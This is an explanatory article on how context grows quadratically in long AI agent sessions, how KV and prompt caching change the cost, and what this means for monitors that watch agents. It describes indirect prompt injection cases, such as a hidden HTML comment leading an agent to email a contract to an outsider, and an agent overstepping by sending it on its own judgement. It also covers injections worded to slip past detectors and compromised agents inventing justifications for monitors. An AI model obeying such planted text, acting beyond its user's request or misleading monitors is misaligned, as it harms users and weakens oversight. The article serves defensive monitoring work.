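# The Quadratic Cost of Long Agent Sessions and What It Means for Monitoring Them

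## How an agent's context grows and what a monitor does

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model work on it with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Before each step, the program sends the model the whole history of the task so far, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A long task can run to hundreds of steps, during which the agent may read web pages written by strangers and act through its user's accounts. Many operators therefore run a monitor, a separate system that examines what the agent reads and does. How much the monitor has to examine depends on how the history grows.

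### Tokens, context and the agent loop

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Software splits the text into tokens, replaces each one with its position in the model's fixed vocabulary, and uses the same vocabulary to turn the model's output back into text. Providers bill by the token.

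A call is one request to the model, and the context is everything the model receives in that call. An agent's context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and what the tools have returned. Anthropic counts all of this, plus the model's new output, toward the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the company's current models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 up to Claude Fable 5.2.

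In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex assembles the first context, with the user's request at the end, and calls the model. The model responds with a tool request to print the README. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the tool request and the file's text to the context, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request. If the user replies, the loop resumes with everything so far still in the context. The research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) works the same way, recording each tool's output and rebuilding the context from that record before every model call.

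Each new context therefore begins with an exact copy of the last one. This copied part, called re-sent context, makes up nearly all of the input in a long session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces one session of a deployed agent from start to finish. At the first step, the system prompt and similar fixed material made up 99.7% of the input. By step 261, the accumulated history of reasoning, tool requests and results had grown to 84.3% of the input, and the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151.

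An agent's context cannot keep growing, because it would fill the context window. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the session and the agent continues from that summary. Of the 3,170 compactions that Chang and colleagues observed in production, 99% shortened the context by more than 70%. The agent then no longer has the details the summary left out, but its operator can still keep a transcript, the complete record of messages, tool requests and results.

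### Attention and the KV cache

Long contexts take a lot of compute mainly because of attention, the operation by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention uses three more vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value carries the information itself. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In the sentence "the agent found the contract and sent it", the query for "it" should match the key for "contract" well, so much of what the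 model computes for "it" comes from "contract".

Each token attends only to the tokens before it. Appending text to a context therefore doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so a server can store them in a KV cache and reuse them.

Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and writes their keys and values into the cache. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time. Each new token's query attends to every stored key and value, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes, and the model then adds the token's own key and value to the cache in every layer. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole context for each new token. Prefill is mostly limited by how fast the chip can calculate, while decode is limited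 by how fast it can fetch the model's parameters and the cached vectors from memory.

The cache also saves work between an agent's calls. If the server still holds the cache from the previous call, it needs to run prefill only on the newly appended tokens, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill. Providers pass on part of the saving as lower prices for cached text. However, each new token must still attend to all the old ones, and the cache takes up space. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 gigabytes of GPU memory for a single coding session on a large model.

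### Three questions for a monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor as "a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful". The monitor may be another language model, a small classifier or a list of rules. A flag may block an action, add a warning to the agent's context or bring in a person.

People can also monitor an agent themselves by approving each command before it runs, but they often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to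 about 5% after fifty or more prompts, so human approval is weakest in long sessions, which most need monitoring.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices on three suppliers' websites and email a summary to a colleague, Alice. One supplier's page has a comment in its HTML code, invisible in a browser, that instructs any AI system to send the customer's current contract to an outside address. Sixty calls later, the agent emails the contract to that address. A monitor might be built to establish what entered the agent's context, what the agent did, or whether the first caused the second. A monitor that does well at one of these tasks can fail at the others.

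Security researchers call the hidden comment an indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in code that browsers do not display. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the company's browser agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but it came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

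A monitor can check what entered the context as soon as the page arrives, before the agent acts on it. A planted instruction does not always lead to harm. When Khodayari and colleagues exposed 13 models to such instructions, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. The monitor can also miss an instruction that an attacker has worded as ordinary business, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the page is safe. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that presents exporting a company's Slack messages to an outside site as part of an onboarding "protocol". The passage got past PromptArmor, a detector for planted instructions.

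A monitor judges what the agent did by comparing the action with the user's request. Sending the contract to a stranger fails that comparison whatever the web page contained. On the prompt injection sessions in their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the agent's action scored 0.99 and monitors judging the content of the conversation scored 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless sessions and 0.5 is guessing. The gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, because the harmless sessions also contain planted instructions, which the agent refused, so the incoming text gives a monitor almost nothing to tell the two groups apart. The result shows clearly that what the agent reads and what it does need separate checks, but it is a poor reason to stop checking what the agent reads.

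Even a complete transcript will not show whether the page caused the email. The agent might have followed the hidden comment, or it might have found the address elsewhere on the site and overstepped by deciding that the supplier would want to see the current terms. The operator needs to know which happened, because in the first case every other session that visited the page is suspect, while in the second the fault lies in the agent. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step at which the agent settled on it. On a standard test, language models that read a failed session and name the step responsible are right only about 14% of the time. Shah instead proposes going back to a step, having the model decide again, running the session forward many times and checking whether the outcome changes.

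He and colleagues turn a similar idea into a live defence. Before each tool request takes effect, their system reruns the agent with the outside text reworded to be less commanding. If the request disappears in the rerun, the system attributes it to the text. This roughly doubles the number of tokens. It can also confuse causing an action with authorising it. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool, the tool's result helps cause a payment that the user authorised. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases of this kind. Moving the needed detail from the user's message to a legitimate tool result shifted a causal score toward indicating an attack every time. The average shift was larger than the one from replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. In the same study, He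 and colleagues' defence blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference within the margin of error. The cases were few and purpose-built, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use, but the problem of confusing cause with permission is real. An operator who can run only one check should probably compare actions with the user's request and leave causes to a later investigation.

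### What a monitor sees, and when

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor partly by its view and its cadence. The view is the part of the transcript the monitor receives at one check, and the cadence is when checks happen during the session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors that differ in what they see and when they run. The first scans each tool result as it enters the context and sees only that result. The second checks actions before they run, except routine ones such as reading files or editing them inside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. In the supplier example, the first monitor might catch the hidden comment. The second never receives the page, so the comment cannot mislead it directly. It can still flag a contract going to an unknown address, but it cannot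 tell where the address came from. Anthropic accepts that limitation to keep planted text from reaching the monitor.

How often a monitor checks matters because harm can happen quickly. In the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, an agent under prompt injection goes from first committing to a harmful act to completing it in a median of two messages. A monitor that checked every twenty messages would usually check after the harmful act was complete. The median is ten messages when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. That leaves more time, but the monitor needs to see more of the session at once, since no single request reveals the project.

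An agent can keep useful records of its own work, but this is not monitoring in the sense of Pramod and colleagues. Codex already has a tool with which the model writes and updates a plan of its task, and an operator could just as easily instruct an agent to log every outside source it reads. This takes little extra computation, because the text is already in the agent's context. But the records are least reliable when they are most needed. An agent that has fallen for a planted instruction writes its log under the influence of that instruction, and He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can invent justifications for what it did. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from the second monitor for much the same reason, since a persuasive explanation could lead the monitor to approve a bad action.

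The total text that an agent sends to its model grows with the square of the number of calls, so a session twice as long involves about four times as much text. A separate monitor that is shown the whole transcript at every step, which is the most thorough arrangement, would have to process the same growing history, and its cost would be added to the agent's. Does this growing cost limit how much of an agent's reading and actions anyone can monitor?

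## Counting the cost of a growing session

### Tokens sent to the model

Suppose an agent makes T calls, and each call adds t tokens to the context, counting both the model's output and what the tools return. The agent sends t tokens with the first call, 2t with the second and tT with the last. The total input is

t × (1 + 2 + … + T) = tT(T + 1)/2

For large T this is close to tT²/2.

In a session of 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the final transcript contains 200,000 tokens, but the agent has sent the model 20.1 million in total, about 100 times as many. Text from the first half of the session makes up three-quarters of that total, because the agent sends it more times than later text. If the supplier's web page with the hidden comment arrives at call 40, the agent sends it 161 times, once with each call from 40 to 200.

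A monitor that received the whole transcript at every call would also take in 20.1 million tokens. Reading the transcript only once, after the session, would reduce that to 200,000, but the agent would already have emailed the contract.

The quadratic growth comes from re-sending the history, and it would appear with any model that keeps nothing between calls. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) derives the same formula and compares it with an agent that holds its context to a fixed size W, whose total input over T turns is TW. With turns of 500 tokens and a limit of 4,000, re-sending everything for 200 turns takes about 13 times as many tokens as keeping the context fixed. Dadhich works for a company that sells context management, but the arithmetic holds. Compaction similarly limits context in real agents, so the quadratic formula applies to each stretch between compactions, not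 to a session of unlimited length.

Other papers describe this growth loosely. Chang and colleagues write that input size scales quadratically with the number of turns. This is true of the session's total input, but the input to a single call grows linearly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, call the growth exponential, but the agent they studied carries its history forward unchanged, which makes the growth quadratic.

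### Attention with and without the cache

Within a single call, the compute needed for attention also grows quadratically with the length of the text. The model compares each token with itself and with every token before it, so a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2. A single pass over a 200,000-token transcript involves about 20 billion pairs in each layer.

The total attention work over a session depends on whether the server keeps the KV cache. Without it, call k processes all kt tokens from scratch and compares about (kt)²/2 pairs. The total over T calls is about t²T³/6 comparisons, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the attention work by eight. The example session would need 1.34 trillion comparisons.

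With the cache, each call processes only its new tokens. According to Chang and colleagues, the attention work for a call with C cached tokens and U new ones grows roughly with U(C + U). For the last call of the example session, that is 1,000 × 200,000, or 200 million pairs, compared with 20 billion for processing the whole context again. The total over all 200 calls is t²T²/2, or 20 billion pairs.

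This is the same number of comparisons as one pass over the final transcript, because the model compares each token with each earlier token once, whether the text arrives all together or in 200 instalments. Recomputing everything at each instalment takes 67 times as many comparisons in the example session. The ratio grows with the length of the session and is roughly T/3 for T instalments.

| What is counted | Approximate formula | Example session |
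|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the final transcript | tT | 200,000 |
| Input tokens over all calls | tT²/2 | 20.1 million |
| Pairs compared, with the KV cache | t²T²/2 | 20 billion |
| Pairs compared, recomputing everything | t²T³/6 | 1.34 trillion |

For monitoring, the two attention figures matter more than the token total. A monitor that ran a second copy of the agent's model and kept its own cache would do about as much attention work as the agent, even if it checked the session at every call. The attention work rises to the trillion figure only if the monitor rereads the session from the beginning at every check.

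The cache works only if each context begins with the same text as the last one. Chang and colleagues ran ten agent applications and found that the server could take up to 99% of the input from the cache in programs that only append to their history, such as Claude Code. In a research agent that rebuilds its context at each step, it could take 1% or less. The server must recompute nearly all of the input for such a program, although the program may also send shorter contexts.

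### When attention outweighs the rest of the model

Attention is only part of the work a model does for each token. The model also multiplies the token's vector by the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this work is the same however long the context is. Comparing the two amounts of work shows when context length starts to matter.

Let d be the model's width, the length of the vector that represents each token. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has about 12d² weights. Attention uses 4d² of these in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the results. The other 8d² are in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each token, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the weights in each layer require about 24d² operations.

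Attention takes about 2d operations per earlier token to compare the query with the key, and another 2d to add the value to the weighted sum. With m earlier tokens, that is 4dm operations per layer, which equals the 24d² operations for the layer's weights when m = 6d. A model with a width of 8,192 therefore does as much arithmetic for attention as for its weights when a token has about 49,000 tokens before it.

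The example session reaches that length around call 49. By the last call, attention takes about four times as much arithmetic per new token as the weights do. Over the whole cached session, it takes about twice as much. When both are counted, recomputing everything would take roughly 78 times as much arithmetic as using the cache.

Early estimates of the computation needed to run language models could leave attention out because contexts were short. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens and treated attention as minor when the context is shorter than 12 times the model's width. The multiple is 12 instead of 6 because the paper's formula counts half as much attention per token of context, which is right for an average over a whole text, since a typical token has only half the text before it. Pope, Douglas and colleagues likewise wrote in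 *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) that the arithmetic of attention can often be excluded for large models. They tested Google's PaLM models with contexts of 2,048 tokens, including a chatbot with 1,920 tokens of cached conversation. At 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 4% to the computation for the weights in a model of width 8,192. At the 166,721 tokens that Chang and colleagues recorded late in one production session, attention would take more than three times as much computation as the weights.

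By 2025, economic models of running language models had to account for long contexts. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) of Epoch AI adds the attention term above to the computation that uses the weights, and includes the time the chip spends reading the KV cache.

The threshold of 6d applies to models in which the queries, keys and values are each as wide as the model, the feed-forward block has two matrices and is four times as wide as the model, every token uses all the weights, and each token attends to all earlier ones. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, assumes a third matrix in the feed-forward block, as in the Llama models. The extra matrix adds to the computation done with the weights and raises the threshold to 8d, or about 65,000 tokens at the same width.

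Other designs lower the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so attention arithmetic overtakes weight arithmetic sooner. DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its KV cache in a way that saves memory but requires about four times as much attention arithmetic. Erdil finds that attention can dominate the cost of models with this kind of cache from about 10,000 tokens. If a provider keeps its model's design secret, an operator can probably only place the threshold between 10,000 and several tens of thousands of tokens. Attention designs that skip or compress earlier tokens would change it again.

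To generate text, the chip must also read the stored keys and values for every token it writes. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts the cache at about 360 kilobytes per token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 gigabytes to generate one token. Suppose the model in the example session writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds. It would then read about 1.4 million gigabytes over the session, a total that also grows with the square of the number of calls. At the memory speed and price Erdil assumes, this takes about seven minutes on one GPU and costs about 24 cents, so a quadratic cost can still be small at this length.

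Long contexts also slow down other users' requests, because servers generate text for several requests together. Chang and colleagues timed a request with 10,000 tokens of context, first alone and then alongside requests with 128,000 tokens. One long request increased the time per generated token by 38%, and two increased it by 80%.

### What real sessions look like

Several studies in 2026 measured token use in actual agent sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the largest public record of everyday use, covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions collected from 43 developers over about eight months. The sessions contain 357,161 model calls and 54.9 billion input tokens. Only 2.34 billion of those tokens were newly processed, including some old text that had dropped out of the cache, so the total input was at least 23 times the amount of new text. The developers used the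 agents for their own research, so the sample may lean toward heavy users.

The median call in these sessions had about 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of newly processed input and 214 tokens of output. In the example session the average context is about 100,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, so its proportions are realistic. *TokTier* (2026) reanalysed the same data and calculated the ratio of each call's total input to its new input. The median ratio was 155 for Claude Code and 119 for Codex, compared with about 100 in the example session.

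Context grows less steeply in real sessions than in the example session. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) followed 23 software-engineering sessions of at least 20 turns and found that mean cached input per turn rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. This is a 5.3-fold increase, compared with 18-fold in the example. One likely reason is that real sessions start with tokens already in context. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found a median starting context of 19,000 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data. Compaction may also limit the size of later contexts.

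*Re-Reading Is Not Free* also found that cache reads made up 94.75% of all the tokens it recorded, output 0.36%, and uncached input 0.017%. The provider's "input tokens" field counts only uncached input, so an operator who added up the input and output fields would miss more than 99% of the tokens.

Most sessions are much shorter than 200 calls. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports a median of 10 tool calls per coding session in one production service. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 15 calls triggered by tool results, while 10% of sessions had more than 135 and 1% had more than 1,107. A session of 200 calls is long but not extreme. At 10 calls of 1,000 tokens each, the total input is only 5.5 times the final transcript, and the context stays far below the length at which attention dominates.

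Benchmarks can make agent sessions look shorter than they are in everyday use. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* examined recent models on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems taken from real software projects. The median run made 42 calls and added about 350 tokens per turn, and contexts reached 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. In everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, the median context was 136,000 tokens. Monitoring costs measured on benchmark runs would probably understate the costs in daily work, where one session often covers several requests.

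Even so, benchmark runs are expensive compared with ordinary chat. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code, mostly because of their input. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads made up the largest share of both tokens and cost in every phase of the work, even with providers' discount for cached text.

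Tokens are sometimes only a small part of what an agent costs to run. Chang and colleagues estimated the full cost of their ten applications, including search services and the machines on which agents run code. For an agent that carries out machine-learning experiments, those machines accounted for over 99% of the cost per request. The same text-based monitor would raise that agent's cost by a much smaller percentage than it would for an agent that mostly reads and writes.

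### Unequal steps and unequal sessions

The formula assumes that every call adds the same amount of text, which is false for real agents. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents, covering two agent programs and two models. The median tool result contained between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the combination of program and model, while the largest contained between 12,854 and 33,494. Bai and colleagues traced one run call by call and saw the same unevenness, with the cost of re-reading rising steadily but spiking when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

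Uneven steps distort the estimate less than one might expect. Text added at call j goes to the model T − j + 1 times, so its contribution to the total depends on its size and when it arrives. If large and small additions are scattered at random, the expected total is the same as with equal steps of the average size. If the large ones come early, the total is higher, but for a given final length it always stays below twice the equal-steps figure. In the extreme case, all 200,000 tokens of the example session would be there from the first call, and the total would be 40 million instead of 20.1 million. In a more ordinary case, the session starts with 19,000 tokens and grows evenly to the same final length, which raises the total by 9%.

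Large additions near the end of a session make the estimate too high instead. The biggest tool result in Kumar's sample would add 6.4 million tokens to the total of a 200-call session if it arrived at call 10, and about 370,000 if it arrived at call 190. Operators who want to reduce the total should therefore look first at long text that arrives early.

The average step size also varies between agents. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, calls that lengthened the context added an average of about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. These averages were well above the median because a few additions were very large. At 1,750 tokens per call, a 200-call session would send about 35 million tokens. The agent programs Kumar studied shorten long tool outputs, which may be why most results were so small. Browser agents can take in much more. When Chang and colleagues gave a web agent three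 representations of each page instead of one, its input per step increased 4.8 times.

In Kumar's data, the number of calls explains 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of tool results explains 4%. The agent with the longest runs also had the smallest tool results. Cost depends on the number of calls partly by definition, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its calls, and Kumar does not show that agents could do the same work in fewer calls. The result still supports using the number of calls, T, as the main variable in a rough estimate.

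T is hard to know in advance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and sometimes up to 30 times as many. Runs with high token use were no more successful than those with moderate use, and in them the agent did more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Human difficulty ratings and the models' own forecasts predicted token use only weakly. The best correlation between a model's forecast and its actual use was 0.39, and all eight models guessed too low. A monitoring budget fixed before a session starts will therefore often be wrong, so it makes more sense to adjust it as the session grows.

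Averages across sessions can mislead even more than averages across steps, because the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of a session's length. Suppose an operator runs ten sessions that average 83 calls, close to the mean in Zhu and colleagues' data, with 1,000 tokens added per call. If all ten have 83 calls, the agents send about 35 million tokens in total. If nine have 20 calls and one has 650, the average is the same, but the agents send about 213 million tokens, almost all in the long session. Zhu and colleagues found a similar skew in cost, with a mean of $9.70 per session at list prices and a median of $0.61. An operator planning to monitor whole transcripts at every call should therefore budget from the full distribution of session lengths, especially the longest few percent.

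## Correcting the estimate for cached context

Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which is nearly all of the input in a long agent session. The example session's 20.1 million input tokens therefore cost far less than the same number of new tokens would. The discount comes from prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the KV cache from one call so that the next call can start from it.

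### How prompt caching works

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how caching works for Claude models. Every request contains the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. The agent program marks a point in the request, usually the end, up to which the server should save its work. The server computes a fingerprint of all the text up to the mark and looks for the same fingerprint among its recent cache entries. If it finds none, it steps back one block at a time (such as a message or a tool result) and checks up to 20 positions. When it finds a match, it reuses the stored keys and values, runs prefill only on the text after the match, and stores a new entry that ends at the mark.

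In the example session, call 1 has nothing to read from the cache, so the server processes 1,000 tokens and writes them to the cache. Call 2 reads those 1,000 tokens and writes the next 1,000. Call 200 reads 199,000 and writes 1,000. Caching does not change the model's output.

The match must be exact from the first token. Each fingerprint covers everything before it, so changing one character invalidates the cache for all the text that follows. A change to the tool definitions, which come first, forces the server to process the whole request again. After an edit to an old message, the server can reuse only the cache for earlier text. Suppose a monitor discovers the supplier's hidden comment after call 100, and the operator deletes the page from the agent's context. The page arrived at call 40, so the next call must process at least the 60,000 tokens after it again. It may have to process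 nearly all 100,000, because the last cache entry before the page is far outside the 20 positions the server checks. At the prices below, this costs between 38 and 63 cents, too little to justify leaving a planted instruction in place.

Standard entries also expire after five minutes, though each use renews them at no charge. The five minutes begin when a request starts, so a response that takes four minutes to write leaves about one minute to start the next request. Customers can pay more for entries that last an hour.

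Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* lists several ordinary events that can also invalidate the cache in the middle of a session. Each model has its own cache, so switching models means processing the entire history again. Changing the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, has the same effect on most models. After compaction, the shortened history no longer matches the stored text. In some configurations, a tool server that disconnects changes the tool list, which invalidates the entire cache even if the user did nothing.

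### What the example session costs

Anthropic sets its cache prices as multiples of a model's input price. Writing to the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and writing to the one-hour cache costs twice as much as input. Reading from the cache costs 0.1 times the input price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5 has the standard multiples and is a convenient baseline. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $5 per million input tokens.

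Without caching, the input of the example session would cost $100.50 (20.1 million tokens at $5 per million). With caching, the server writes each of the 200,000 tokens to the cache once, which costs $1.25 at $6.25 per million. Reading the other 19.9 million from the cache costs $9.95 at $0.50 per million, so the total is $11.20. These figures leave out the model's output, which would add $1.00 if the model wrote 200 tokens per call.

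With an input price p, a write multiple w and a read multiple r, the general formula is

p × [w × tT + r × tT(T − 1)/2]

The write term grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the read term grows with the square of that number. Caching makes the read term ten times smaller, but it is still quadratic. Doubling the session to 400 calls therefore raises the cached cost from $11.20 to $42.40, or 3.8 times. Quadratic growth also limits how far the discount extends a session. Although each re-sent token costs a tenth as much with caching, a budget of $100.50 pays for only about three times as many calls, 622 instead of 200.

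| Model | Input price per million | Cache read per million | Example session, uncached | Example session, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $100.50 | $11.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $160.80 | $5.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $80.40 | $4.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $40.20 | $2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, or $0.50 for long prompts | $0.01, or $0.05 for long prompts | $8.03 | $0.87 |

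Lower read prices delay the point where the quadratic term dominates. With steps of equal size, total spending on reads passes total spending on writes after 26 calls at a read-price multiple of 0.1, after 51 at 0.05 and after 101 at 0.025. Haiku 5.5 is the cheapest model in the table, but its price per token rises fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The second half of the Haiku session costs 81 of the total 87 cents.

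exe.dev, which develops the coding agent Shelley, points out that the read charge is proportional to the number of tokens in the context times the number of calls. In the example session the two grow together, so the charge looks quadratic. If the same 200,000 tokens arrived in 50 calls of 4,000, the session would cost $3.70 on Opus 5. In 400 calls of 500, it would cost $21.20. exe.dev therefore considers it a mistake for agent programs, including its own, to refuse to return a long file in one piece. The agent will read the whole file anyway, and reading it in five calls means sending the rest of the history five times.

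### Savings in practice

In one feature-building session that exe.dev examined, cache reads made up half of the cumulative cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% of the final $12.93 bill. The corresponding share in the example session is 82% with output included. The exe.dev session was a single one of the author's own, but exe.dev also plotted the costs of 250 random conversations from its records. Those that reached 100,000 tokens differed widely in cost, partly because the number of calls they took to get there varied greatly.

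The most controlled comparison, *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), covers three providers. Its agents answered research questions by searching the web, in 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching strategy. In the baseline sessions, a random identifier at the start of every prompt prevented caching. With the best strategy for each model, caching reduced the cost by between 41% (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and about 80% (OpenAI's GPT-5.2). Savings on GPT-4o's input could not exceed 50%, because OpenAI charged half price for its cached tokens.

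These percentages are a poor guide to long sessions. The agents had a system prompt of 10,000 tokens, and caching that prompt alone saved about as much as caching the whole context (78.5% against 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Lumer and colleagues therefore mostly measured the reuse of a fixed block, whose cost grows in proportion to the number of calls, rather than the reuse of a growing history. They also filled the cache before each experiment and recorded those writes separately, which slightly overstates the savings. When they lengthened the system prompt to 50,000 tokens, the savings rose to 88% for Sonnet 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5.2, close to the 89% in the example session.

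To study longer histories, Kumar recalculated the cost of the 600 coding runs under a simulated cache whose entries never expired. The cache supplied 98.6% of the input. Charging full price for all input would have overstated the cost by a factor of 7.1 on average, rising from 5.3 in runs of fewer than 40 calls to 8.0 in runs of more than 130. The average factor falls to 4.0 if the cache is 90% effective and to 2.4 if it is 75% effective.

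Cost in these runs grew with the number of calls raised to the power 1.23, so doubling the calls multiplied the cost by about 2.3, well short of the fourfold increase that quadratic growth would produce. Output and the starting context add costs that grow only linearly, and the longest runs had smaller tool results. An operator who extrapolates from past bills should expect growth between linear and quadratic, and closer to quadratic as sessions get longer.

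Cached text is billed at a tenth of the list price, so removing it is worth less effort. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, Chen and Shi (2026) tested their own gateway, which shortens an agent's requests on the way to the model. On one coding task, compressing files and tool results removed only about 2,000 tokens from a typical later request, all billed at the cached price. Over five turns of another session, however, total savings from compression grew with the square of the number of turns, because the shortened text stayed in the history. Removing the definitions of irrelevant tools saved a constant amount, about 21,000 tokens per turn.

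The number of turns mattered more than either. The same task took from 7 to 18 turns, and in one comparison the compressed runs took 18 and cost $0.64 while the uncompressed ones took 7 and cost $0.23. On different hardware the result was reversed. The samples are too small to estimate the savings reliably, but they are consistent with the rule that cost depends on context size times the number of calls. In one test the gateway's makers removed the tool that lets an agent retrieve the original text. The agent reconstructed the text with extra searches, took 46 turns and spent 3.2 times as much.

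### When the cache fails

Large deployments achieve high rates of cache reuse. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of agent traffic in which the cache supplied over 95% of each turn's input. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11.7 million requests made to a general-purpose agent platform over two weeks. In the median request, 98.1% of the input came from the cache.

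But the median doesn't show cache misses, which are expensive. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 6.34% of requests had no cached input at all. Reuse was often close to zero after a model switch, and it fell as the time between requests grew. After the agent stopped to ask the user a question, 23% of the next requests took less than half of their input from the cache, probably in many cases because the cached entries were gone by the time the user answered.

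A cache miss at call 200 of the example session means writing 200,000 tokens for $1.25, when a hit would have cost 11 cents. If one call in twenty missed at random, the session would cost $16.92 instead of $11.20. *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) finds the same sensitivity in a large set of published coding runs, priced at the rates for Claude Fable 5. Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 89%, one rate reported for Claude Code, raises the total cost by 84%. Other measurements put Claude Code's hit rate at 95%, so the rate is uncertain.

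Cache misses caused by long pauses are the easiest to plan for. Using the one-hour cache for the whole example session would add 75 cents. Without it, each pause of between five minutes and an hour would cost about 58 cents in the middle of the session and $1.15 at the end. An agent that often waits for a person to approve its actions should probably use the longer cache.

Programming errors are harder to notice. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 produced no error message, because the model still gave correct answers and only the bill or the usage report was wrong. The most common cause, with 37 cases, was code that checked a list of model names to decide whether to use caching, so a new or renamed model lost it without warning. In 13 other cases, the program put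 a changing value, such as the current time, into text that was supposed to be reused. One agent rebuilt its system prompt every turn, which raised its costs by about 75%. The sample includes only defects that someone found and fixed, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

Caching can cost more than no caching if text before the cache mark changes on every call, because the customer pays the write premium for the entire context each time and never gets the discounted read price. The input for the example session would cost $125.63 in that case.

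Routing an agent's traffic through a gateway can also raise its cost. Anthropic warns that if a gateway strips the cache marks from Claude Code's requests, the whole conversation history counts as uncached input on every turn. A gateway is a natural place to log or inspect an agent's actions, so a badly built monitoring tool could multiply the cost of running the agent.

### What a cache read costs the provider

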